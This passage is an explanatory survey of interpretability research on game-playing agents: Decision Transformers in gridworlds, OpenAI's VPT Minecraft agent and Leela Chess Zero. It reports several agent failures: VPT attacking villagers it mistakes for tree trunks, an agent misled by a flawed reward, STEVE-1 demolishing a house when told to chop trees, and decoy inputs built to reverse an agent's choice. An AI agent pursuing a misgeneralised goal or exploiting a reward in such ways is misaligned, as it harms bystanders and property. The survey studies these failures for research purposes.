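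Ablation showed that a different component, head 1, stops the agent at balls. Bloom replaced each component's output with its average. Without head 1, the agent walked into balls even with a target of 0.9. Without head 0, and with a target of −1, it entered the goal from above. Without the feed-forward layer, it entered the goal from the left. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave similar results. The ablations also exposed a weakness of direct attribution, which on its own assigns to the feed-forward layer an effect that began in a head. The feed-forward layer amplifies what the heads write, so removing a head shrinks both the head's term in the sum and the feed-forward layer's.

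To explain how head 1 does its job, Bloom used a distinction from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) between where a head takes information from and what that information does to the output. For a network with one attention layer and nothing else, *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023) writes the entire output as

T(X) = X(W_U W_E)ᵀ + Σ_h A_h X(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)ᵀ.

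X holds the input tokens, W_E turns them into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into scores. The first term is the direct path from input to output, and each head h adds one more term. The head's attention weights A_h depend on the product of its query and key matrices, which is the query-key (QK) circuit. The product of its output and value matrices, W_O^h W_V^h, is the output-value (OV) circuit. An attention map shows A_h but not the OV circuit.

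When the square ahead of the agent isn't empty, head 1 shifts attention from the return token to the state token. The OV circuit then lowers the score for "forward" if the object number ahead is high, as it is for a ball. Bloom adds that the agent also loses a push forward when the head stops attending to the return token, because that token's vector points towards "forward" with a strength of about 1.13. This figure is only suggestive, since the head multiplies the vector by its own matrices. The goal has an even higher object number than a ball, so the head should also lower the score for "forward" when the goal is ahead. Presumably the state token's push of 1.42 outweighs this when the target is high.

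Bloom presents the analysis as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence. The model has one layer, three actions and hardly any non-linear steps, and Bloom chose training settings to make it easy to interpret. The analysis's success is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on a larger Decision Transformer.

### MemoryDT and the agent it imitates

The one-layer model had no memory. In May 2023 Bloom described a larger model, MemoryDT, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at one end of a corridor beside a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. The far end has a key on one side and a ball on the other. The agent earns a reward only for going to the object that matches the instruction. Unlike in the T-Maze, the two targets can swap sides, so the agent has to combine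 the instruction with the layout.

Bloom generated the training data by training a recurrent network with PPO until it solved the task reliably, then recording 24,000 episodes. The network sampled its actions at a temperature of 1 in a third of the episodes and 5 in the rest. Sampling divides the action scores by the temperature before the softmax. If there are only two actions and the better one scores 5 points higher, its probability is 0.993 at temperature 1 and 0.731 at temperature 5. (Bloom describes the lower setting as slightly above the one used in training, though a temperature of 1 normally leaves the probabilities unchanged.) At temperature 5 the network wandered off course and sometimes recovered, so the transformer could also learn from mistakes and recoveries.

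Bloom calls MemoryDT an agent simulator because it learned to predict the moves of these two versions of one player. Bloom had already spent some time trying to train a transformer online, and this approach made that unnecessary. It is also convenient because the original player has a known goal and an experimenter can switch between good and bad play by changing one number.

But a network that copies a goal-directed player need not work the way the player does. MemoryDT also copied habits unrelated to the task, such as "drop" and "done" actions that the original agent had picked up because its training rewarded some randomness. When someone steers MemoryDT off the usual route, its predictions become more scattered, which Bloom interprets as a shift to imitating the higher-temperature player. A change in behaviour may thus reflect a different inference about which player produced the trajectory,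 which could not happen in an agent trained directly on reward. Bloom planned to compare MemoryDT's preferences with the original agent's, but the post doesn't include that comparison.

MemoryDT has three layers with eight heads each and reads 26 tokens, which cover nine time steps without the final action. Each observation consists of 980 on-or-off values, so object types such as ball and goal are no longer encoded as larger and smaller numbers on the same scale. However, the model again uses layer normalisation, so the scores can no longer be split exactly.

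Without intervention, MemoryDT walks four steps to the end of the corridor, turns towards the object that matches the instruction and steps forward. With a target return of 0, it turns the other way. This turn is its only real decision. In one of the four versions of the task, the instruction is a key and the key is on the left. There, with a target return near 0.9, the most probable actions are three right turns instead of one left turn. The second brings the instruction back into view, and after the third the agent goes on to collect the reward.

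### From the instruction to the turn

Bloom traced how the instruction reaches the decision in that same version. The key appears in the first frame, on the square to the agent's left, and is out of view by the time the agent faces the wall. An attention map for one head in the first layer showed the later state tokens attending to the first frame. They still did when Bloom changed the target from 0.9 to 0, but the return and action tokens now attended to a return token from the middle of the walk. The map suggested a route for the instruction, which patching could test.

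For the patching experiment, Bloom changed the key in the first frame to a ball. The score for "left" minus the score for "right" went from −0.066, which is close to indifference, to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right, where the ball was. Bloom then patched individual values between the two runs and measured how much of the gap each patch closed:

restored share = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt),

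where "clean" is the difference in the original run and "corrupt" the difference after the edit. A patch that returned the difference to about −4.17 would have a share of 0.5. The results showed the information passing directly from the position of the first frame to that of the last, where the network predicts the turn. Bloom gives the target in this run as 0, but the numbers fit 0.9 better. According to the same post, the model hesitates in this layout only near 0.9, and turning right after the edit is the correct move. The two labels are probably swapped.

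Bloom traced the information only as far as the last frame and did not identify the components that combine the instruction with the layout of the targets, so the post offers no complete circuit. Patching the return-to-go was even harder because the reward comes only at the end, so the same number appears at every time step. When Bloom changed all the copies, patching one feed-forward output in the middle layer restored 0.87 of the gap, while patching the one in the next layer restored nothing. Bloom found this strange and said it might be a mistake. The result may still be correct, because the residual connection can carry the middle layer's output past the last feed-forward layer to the action scores.

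### Decoy objects built from the embeddings

In October 2023, Bloom and Jay Bailey studied the network's embeddings, which come before the first layer, in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023). Every possible fact about an observation, such as "key at (2,6)", has its own learned vector, and the token for a frame is the sum of the vectors for the facts that are true of it. The agent is always at (3,6) in its own view, so the instruction first appears at (2,6). After the agent turns or looks back, the instruction appears at other positions, including (0,5) and (4,2).

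Bloom and Bailey collected the vectors for keys and balls at these positions and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, which they named the instruction feature, accounted for 60% of the variation. Along it, keys fell on one side of zero and balls on the other, wherever the objects were.

The finding led to a prediction about frames the model had never encountered. If every key adds 1 along this direction and every ball adds −1, a first frame with the instruction "key" has a value of 1. Leaving the key in place and adding a ball at (0,5) lowers the value to 0, and adding a second ball at (4,2) lowers it to −1, the same value as for a real ball instruction. Adding two balls should therefore reverse the agent's turn, and adding one should move it halfway toward that reversal.

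The first half of the prediction largely held. Two decoys usually produced 80% to 90% of the change in scores caused by swapping the real instruction, and 92% at best. The effect was smaller because the decoys did not move the token as far along the direction as the real swap did. Bloom and Bailey also changed the value along the direction without adding any objects, and the action scores responded in much the same way, so the decoys probably work through the instruction feature rather than a side effect of an unfamiliar frame. The decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same recordings, though it was a close variant of MemoryDT.

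Single decoys had about half the effect in roughly half of the cases and very little in others, which was unexpected. In one case, a key at (0,5) produced 43% of the effect and a key at (4,2) only 3%, although the two positions should have been interchangeable.

The correct turn is an "exclusive or" of the instruction and the layout, so changing either one should always reverse it. MemoryDT mostly followed this rule, but with a high target and the layout "key-ball", reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the preferred turn. This appears to be the layout in which the model hesitates and looks back. The scores changed in proportion to the feature in some cases and along an S-shaped curve in others, so more than one mechanism may use the feature.

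These experiments go further than most attention-map analyses because Bloom and Bailey predicted the effect of an untried input and then tested it. But they measured action scores at a single decision, after four steps forward, not the outcomes of complete episodes. They also warn against generalising from one model and treat the layers that read the instruction feature as a black box.

In a later progress report for Manifund, one of the project's funders, Bloom mentions several negative results from the search for circuits and attributes them partly to the way the network spreads its processing over many components. Bloom doesn't claim there that the project advanced the field much, and moved on to language models. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) has since examined another three-layer transformer, which learns to navigate new gridworlds and branching mazes from a record of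 earlier exploration. This model stores intermediate results in the tokens of its memory and retrieves them when it has to act, so a large attention weight on a past moment may mean that the model is retrieving one of these results.

### Embedding statistics in Elastic Decision Transformers

*Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) also tries to explain a Decision Transformer's behaviour from its embeddings, but with statistics instead of interventions. It studies the Elastic Decision Transformer (EDT), which varies the length of the history it uses so that it can combine good stretches from mediocre recordings. The study adds a form of intrinsic motivation, a training signal that doesn't come from the task's reward. A small network learns to reproduce the output of another network whose random weights never change, and its errors are largest on unfamiliar inputs.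 Online agents can use this error as a reward for exploring, but here, where training is offline, it is an extra term in the loss. The small network takes the state embeddings as input in one variant, EDT-SIL, and the transformer's output in the other, EDT-TIL.

The tests used four simulated robots. On the cleaner of two sets of recordings, the largest gain was on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where EDT-TIL raised the score from 68.5 to 73.5. The best gains on the other three robots were about 2 points or less, and for two of those robots they were within the spread between training runs. Guiducci and colleagues then calculated three properties of the state embeddings: total variance, average length and average cosine similarity, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. For each robot they report the property that correlates most strongly with the score.

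Each of these correlations is calculated from three points, the standard model and the two variants. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed variables would show a correlation of 0.95 or stronger in either direction about one time in five, and picking the strongest of three properties makes a high correlation even more likely. The paper also lists the embedding properties for the second, noisier set of recordings, and applying the same formula to them gives the last column below.

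| Robot | Property | Correlation reported, cleaner recordings | Correlation calculated, noisier recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Total variance | −0.907 | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Total variance | +0.850 | +0.25 |
| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.658 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.950 | −0.93 |

The relation reverses for Ant and weakens for HalfCheetah. It persists for Hopper and Walker2d, but in opposite directions, so even there the figures do not support a general rule about which embeddings are good. On the cleaner recordings, EDT-SIL made the embeddings more compact for three of the four robots, but the variance rose slightly for HalfCheetah, so the effect was not as consistent as the paper describes.

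Guiducci and colleagues conclude from the correlations that intrinsic motivation improves decisions by shaping the embeddings. The trained networks' embeddings do differ, but the extra loss could improve the score by one route and change the embeddings by another, which would produce the same correlations. Guiducci and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few environments, and they propose extending the analysis to the transformer's outputs and to the course of training. Testing whether the geometry matters would require altering the embeddings of a trained network, as Bloom and Bailey did, and checking whether the robots walk differently.

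## The VPT Minecraft agent

VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI agent from 2022, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and turn them into tools. It has to make thousands of decisions, whereas MemoryDT made only one real decision, at the end of a short corridor. VPT sees only the screen image and acts through the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI published the trained network, so outside researchers could draw its attention maps, feed it altered images and remove parts of it.

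### From videos to a diamond pickaxe

VPT's task is to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of arriving in a new world. Proficient human players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent has to chop wood, build a crafting table, make a wooden and then a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and dig for diamonds. Each item on the way earns a reward, from 1/8 for a log to 8 for the diamond pickaxe. An agent that starts from random weights hardly ever gets that far, since breaking a single log takes about 60 attack actions in a row.

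Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) began with behaviour cloning in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Online videos of Minecraft are plentiful but don't record which keys the player pressed. So the team paid people to play while a program logged their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This network got 90.6% of key presses right. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with its inferred actions, and the policy learned to predict those labels from past frames alone.

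After more cloning on videos of early play, the agent practised for about 230,000 hours of game time with a policy gradient method. To stop it from losing skills that it did not yet need, such as smelting, Baker and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

ρ · KL(π_pretrained, π).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the pretrained policy's. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 each round, so after about 4,000 rounds it was near 0.027. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than crafting tables.

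The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, found diamonds in about 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

Pretraining on video mainly saved human labour. Baker and colleagues estimate that about $2,000 worth of recorded play would have been enough to label the videos, whereas recording a comparable amount of play directly would have cost millions. Training still required a lot of computation. Pretraining the full 500-million-parameter model took nine days on 720 GPUs, and reinforcement learning on a smaller version took another six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs.

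That smaller version, with about 250 million parameters, is the one researchers have examined. A convolutional network turns each frame into one token, and four attention layers of 16 heads each combine the newest frame with earlier ones from a memory of 128 frames. At 20 frames per second, the memory covers 6.4 seconds, or 1% to 4% of a successful run, which takes 3 to 10 minutes. Older frames can still have an indirect influence, because the vectors that the upper layers store for each frame already contain information from earlier frames. With four layers, information could in principle pass along a chain of about 500 frames, or 25 seconds.

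### What the attention maps show

VPT can keep track of a ten-minute task despite its short memory. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that a single frame often shows what the agent needs to do next. If the row of items at the bottom of the screen includes a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next job is to find iron. But VPT also copes when its items are in parts of the inventory hidden until it opens a menu, so they suspected that it uses past frames as well.

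A plot of the attention weights covers the first 1,000 frames of an episode, up to when the agent makes a stone pickaxe. For each remembered frame, it shows the largest weight that any of the 64 heads gave it. The three or four most recent frames always have high weights. Diagonal lines further back mark single frames that some head kept attending to as they aged. These key-frames include ones where the agent has just destroyed a dirt or cobblestone block, and one with the message that appears when it makes a stone pickaxe.

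Jucys and colleagues suspect that the agent uses the recent frames to track what it has just been doing and the key-frames to track which stage of the task it has reached. They call their readings of individual key-frames "of course speculative" and in need of more evidence. Their picture can also make a key-frame seem more important to the network than it is, because they combined the heads so that a frame looks dark if even one of the 64 attends to it.

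Some heads had patterns of their own, which recurred from episode to episode. (Numbering starts at zero, so head 0.8 is in the first layer.)

| Head | Pattern in the attention weights |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open |
| 0.9 | Attends to the previous frame, but to the current one while the inventory opens or closes |
| 1.2 | Attends mostly to every fourth frame |
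| 2.2 | Attends to the current frame when the agent looks up, and often to particular older frames otherwise |

Head 3.3 stood out in a plot of the heads' outputs rather than their attention patterns. Its output changed as soon as the agent had finished one subtask and needed its crafting table, and the change lasted while the agent selected the table, jumped, placed it underneath itself and opened it.

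### Changing what the agent sees

Head 1.2 still attended to every fourth frame when Jucys and colleagues showed VPT the first frame of an episode 1,000 times. The pattern must therefore depend on the frames' positions in the sequence, so this part of the map would look much the same if nothing were happening in the game. The pattern may have started with the animation of the agent's swinging arm, which loops every four frames, but the researchers did not test that.

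In another test, they replaced the 50th frame of an episode with an image of the open inventory. Head 0.1 then attended mainly to that image for most of the time it stayed in memory. The inserted frame still changed the action probabilities after it had left the 128-frame window, but only by about 0.1%. This confirms that information can outlast the window.

They also replaced 128 frames in a row with solid red, which filled the memory with useless images. The attention maps revealed little about the effect. The probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, while the less certain probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. The agent was facing a tree, so it may not have needed its memory to choose to attack.

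The most drastic intervention was to reset the memory at every step. VPT could then barely reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. This is strong evidence that the agent needs its memory, but not that it needs the particular key-frames in the maps. During training, the memory was normally empty only at the start of a video or episode, so some of the failure may come from combining an empty memory with scenes from later in the game.

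### Removing parts of the network

VPT samples its actions from the probabilities it assigns them, so two episodes that start identically can turn out very differently. In one episode, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table, but it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find a tree. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. Because episodes vary this much and each takes about 15 minutes of processor time, judging every ablation by complete episodes would have been impractical, so they measured changes in the action probabilities instead.

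They recorded 300 frames in which the agent attacks and then looks up to chop logs, and replayed them to the network. Each head produces 128 numbers per frame, for a total of 8,192 across the four layers. They set these to zero one at a time, for every frame, and noted how the probability of attacking changed. Some of these ablations had a clear effect when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, but even the most effective one did almost nothing when the probability was near 0% or 100%.

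The most influential numbers in the first layer belonged to head 0.9. Joseph, Zholus and colleagues had already singled out this head by a different method in *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023). They replaced each head's whole output with its average and found that doing this to head 0.9 shifted the score for attacking relative to other actions, though the agent still completed its tasks about as well as before. The head's attention map doesn't suggest a connection with attacking, since the head mostly attends to the previous frame. VPT receives no record of its own actions, so one guess is that the head uses the previous image to detect that an attack is already under way.

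One explanation for the weak ablations is saturation. The softmax compresses scores near the ends of the scale, so the same push on the scores can change the probability a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose that an ablation always lowers the log-odds of attacking, ln(p/(1−p)), by exactly 1:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
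| 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −0.00006 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.231 | −0.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99973 | −0.00017 | −0.00017 |

VPT often operates in the bottom row. When it stands in front of a tree, it attacks with a probability above 99.99%. Such a high probability helps it sustain an attack, since the chance of attacking for 60 frames in a row is 99.4% at 99.99% per frame, but only 55% at 99%.

Saturation remains a possible explanation for the confident attacks. Jucys and colleagues doubted that it was the full explanation, because log probabilities gave almost the same results as probabilities. But the last column of the table shows that the log probability also flattens out when the probability is close to 1, so it could reveal a hidden effect only near 0. There, their log-probability plot does show some effect that the ordinary plot lacks. Measuring the log-odds would settle the question. Joseph's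 team compared scores before the softmax and did find a shift.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends using log probability when a model is almost always right. In Huang's main test, the language model GPT-2 copied words with 99.5% accuracy, but its average log probability for the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. This left much more room for the measure to change than there is when VPT attacks a tree.

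The main rival explanation is redundancy, meaning that another part of the network can do the removed head's work. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation when they ablated many of the individual heads.

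*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts counteract a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on in response to damage. If a head adds 3 to a score and a later part subtracts a third of that, the head's net contribution is 2. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 2 and the head seems less important than it is. In four language models, the paper found that 52 of 81 candidate directions counteracted the signal in this way.

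All of this evidence comes from language models. Redundancy would explain why VPT still finishes its tasks without head 0.9, but it does not by itself explain why ablations matter only when the agent is uncertain. The backup heads would also have to be stronger when the agent is sure, which could happen if several heads recognise a tree at close range. Ablating groups of heads and recording the log-odds would help distinguish the two explanations.

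The single-number ablations were also very small, each removing 1/128 of one head's output. A much larger intervention did change a confident decision to attack. Jucys and colleagues recorded the activity of a feed-forward layer in the first transformer block, once in front of a tree and once in an empty field, and subtracted the field's values from the tree's. When they added three times this difference to the running network, VPT kept punching the air with no tree in sight, and when they subtracted it, the agent failed to punch a tree right in front of it. So the decision to attack can be changed from inside the network, but apparently not by changing any one number. The method was crude, and adding the difference also left the agent unable to complete tasks it could complete before.

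### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues found their most striking result without using the attention maps. Image-recognition networks often rely on incidental features of a scene, and the researchers guessed that VPT might recognise trees in this way. They looked for Minecraft villagers standing under leaves in brown clothes, which could resemble a tree trunk. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped after they ran away.

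The researchers then tried to trick VPT by replacing the trunk of a tree with a villager, held in place by four invisible blocks, and leaving logs and leaves above it. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In one episode, VPT attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected no wood.

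Jucys and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a different kind of failure from VPT's own training, in which the agent failed to actually craft items because the reward function was subtly misleading. The reward did not cause the villager failure. Chopping tree trunks was a good strategy throughout training, and nothing in training taught the agent to distinguish a trunk from a brown figure under leaves.

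One could also attribute the villager's death to an error of perception. An agent with the acceptable goal of collecting wood that mistakes a villager for a trunk would behave the same way as an agent with the goal of hitting brown things under leaves. Some evidence favours misperception. In a picture of one convolutional layer's activity, the villager and the tree had no clear boundary between them. Jucys and colleagues did not vary the clothes, the leaves and the villager's stillness separately, so it is unclear which of them VPT responds to.

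Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran that kind of test in small mazes. They trained 108 convolutional agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, trained some of them on a second goal, and then offered each agent pairs of objects. The agents' choices were mostly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. Researchers could use the same method to find out what VPT treats as a tree.

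Another response to goal misgeneralisation is to change the training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on randomly varied gridworlds with methods that seek out the worlds where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, but they did not always find the ideal policy.

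Jucys and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the trained agent by blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. VPT stopped hitting the air as it ran and did not attack the villager. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig down through the grass, presumably because those attacks fell below the threshold, and it could not finish its task. They describe the trial as preliminary. It shows that a probability threshold is difficult to use as a safety check, because it can also block actions that are harmless and necessary.

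### One checkpoint, and the agents that followed

Every result on the attention heads comes from one trained network, and Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a "behavioral biology lab with a single rat". Baker's team also ran its reinforcement learning only once. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can perform equally well in training but behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Another VPT might spare the villager, or have no head that attends to every fourth frame. Jucys and colleagues also tested STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees near a village, it spent several minutes demolishing a house. This suggests that such confusions are not unique to one network, but STEVE-1 is built on VPT and may have inherited the problem.

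*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more independent comparison, using an agent for a strategy game with hidden opponents. Most of the agent's 56 attention heads had no clear interpretation, and the apparent role of many heads changed when the agent first met an enemy. One head concentrated on plausible locations of the opposing general, and on the actual location once the agent had seen it. As with VPT's key-frames, the attention maps do not establish that the head affects the agent's moves.

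*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents a later agent, Dreamer 4, which first learns to predict how the game will respond to each action and then practises inside those predictions. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it outperformed the version of VPT trained only on recordings while using 100 times less data. That comparison excludes the fully trained VPT, which also practised in the real game.

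*Optimus-2* (2025) describes a newer Minecraft agent that uses a language model to interpret its goal and VPT to turn the result into mouse and keyboard actions. Replacing VPT with a small two-layer network made the agent noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to VPT's extensive pretraining on gameplay. The villager test would be a quick way to check whether the newer agent has inherited VPT's mistakes.

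## Leela Chess Zero and its look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine developed by volunteers. Its neural network plays strong chess without search, and several researchers have tested whether it computes future moves before choosing the next one. Chess suits these tests better than Minecraft because a chess puzzle has one correct answer. An experimenter can therefore tell whether an intervention makes the network play worse, and can name in advance the squares that should matter.

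### The network and its training

The full engine uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within a single pass through its layers. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its input is 64 tokens, one for each square, which encode the piece on that square and general facts such as castling rights. The network originally received the seven previous positions as well, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them, because altering one board is much easier than altering a whole history and keeping it plausible.

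After the last layer, a policy head scores every move from the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). A value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind, with no search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

The training data come from games that the engine plays against itself. For each turn it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out in detail. The search records how often it has visited each move, N, and the average value Q of the positions it reached that way. At every step it follows the move with the highest

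Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where P is the policy head's probability for the move and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with P = 0.6, 70 visits and an average value of 0.10 gets 0.10 + 2 × 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.27. A sacrifice with P = 0.05, two visits and an average value of 0.30 gets 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/3 = 0.63, so the search tries the sacrifice next. A good move can therefore collect most of the visits even if the policy head gave it a low probability.

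Training then pushes the policy head's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits, and the value head's output towards the result of the game. A move with 700 of 1,000 visits gets a target of 0.7. The network thus learns to produce in one pass what the search needed many passes to find. Jenner and colleagues studied a network that was trained on the recorded searches of an earlier Leela model rather than on its own searches.

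### Attention on a chessboard

Each attention head in this network has a table of 64 by 64 attention weights, and a program can draw any row of the table as a shaded chessboard. Each token always represents the same square, such as h4. Information about a move tends to stay on the squares involved, probably because the policy head has to read it from there at the end.

Many of the attention maps look like diagrams of how chess pieces move. Jenner and colleagues inspected the 360 heads by eye and found 22 that attend to squares a knight's move away, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports the same kinds of head in a larger network, along with some more unusual ones. One always attends to the opponent's queen, and another to squares of the same colour as the square it attends from.

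These attention maps can still mislead. Monroe and Chalmers report that a piece-movement head keeps its pattern after the last piece of that type has left the board, so a knight-shaped map isn't evidence that a knight matters. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by Leela Chess Zero's developers, describes a head that normally attends to the opposing pieces that can reach a given square. In one position it linked a knight on d4 to f6, even though a knight can't move from d4 to f6. The developers guess that the head checks whether a piece's square is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from f6 and, separately, whether any piece of the same type can reach f6. The knight on d4 would pass both checks, because d4 is a bishop's move from f6 and a different knight could reach f6.

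The post also mentions that in layer 12, about half of the heads attend to b2, b4 and a3 for no visible reason. The developers suspect that the tokens for these squares store information about the whole board. If so, the attention they receive would have little to do with the pieces on them.

### A puzzle in three moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. To find positions that call for look-ahead, they discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which kept the lines close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5%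 of the original set.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. This moves the pawn off the h-file, so White can move a rook from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. The sacrifice works only because of the rook move, so a network that finds it by look-ahead should store important information at h4 before choosing the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. To make an altered version of each position, a program tried hundreds of small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept one that ruined the correct move according to the full network but hardly affected the tiny network's output. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. They then copied values from the altered position's run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

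In an early layer, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers the most sensitive square was h4, and in the late layers it was g6, whose final vector feeds directly into the score of the knight move.

The other puzzles showed the same pattern on average. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, the team measured the effect of the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, which turns 50% into 37%. This comparison is demanding because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked afterwards as the most damaging of 61.

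The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues are not sure why, but the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles.

### From h4 to g6

If the third move matters for the first, some part of the network has to carry information between the two moves' target squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was from the first move's target square to the third move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight from g6 to h4.

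They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. It is striking that one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights can matter this much, especially after the weak effects of single ablations in Minecraft. The experiment is also unusually direct, because the researchers took a hypothesis from an attention map and changed exactly the weight it was about. But in most puzzles the log-odds fell by less than 1.5, so the information probably has other routes as well.

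A further experiment tested whether the piece-movement heads help compute the consequences of the third move. For example, if that move would put a rook on h4, rook heads could pass this information to the squares the rook would attack. In puzzles whose lines continue after the third move, the team zeroed all the weights that carry information out of the move's target square in the heads for the relevant piece, except those to the piece's starting square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same ablation had little effect when applied to heads for other pieces or to a random square.

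Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its weights. It gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where h_y is the vector on square y, h_t is the vector on the first move's target, and U, V and c are learned. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that y is the target of the third move. This probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%, so it cannot be solving the puzzles by itself. In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues add that their results also hold for the value head, which shares the same 15 layers.

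### What the choice of puzzles implies

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solved because their methods look for one particular future line, and when the network fails, it might be representing any of many wrong lines. The 92% therefore comes from puzzles in which the line is nearly forced and the network is already known to find each of the solver's moves when it reaches that position. It does not measure how often the network predicts the course of a game. Testing only solved puzzles also leaves open whether the network fails the others because its look-ahead breaks down.

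The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may therefore be specialised for lines in which the player gives up one piece to make way for another. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position or that it compares several lines, and they do not have a full description of the algorithm.

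### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025) clarified the dependence on sacrifices in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* by grouping the puzzles according to where the moves land. The knight puzzle belongs to group 112 because its first two moves land on one square (g6) and its third on another (h4). In group 123, all three moves land on different squares. Patching L12H12 had a larger effect than patching any other head in the 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect in the 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in lines that do not.

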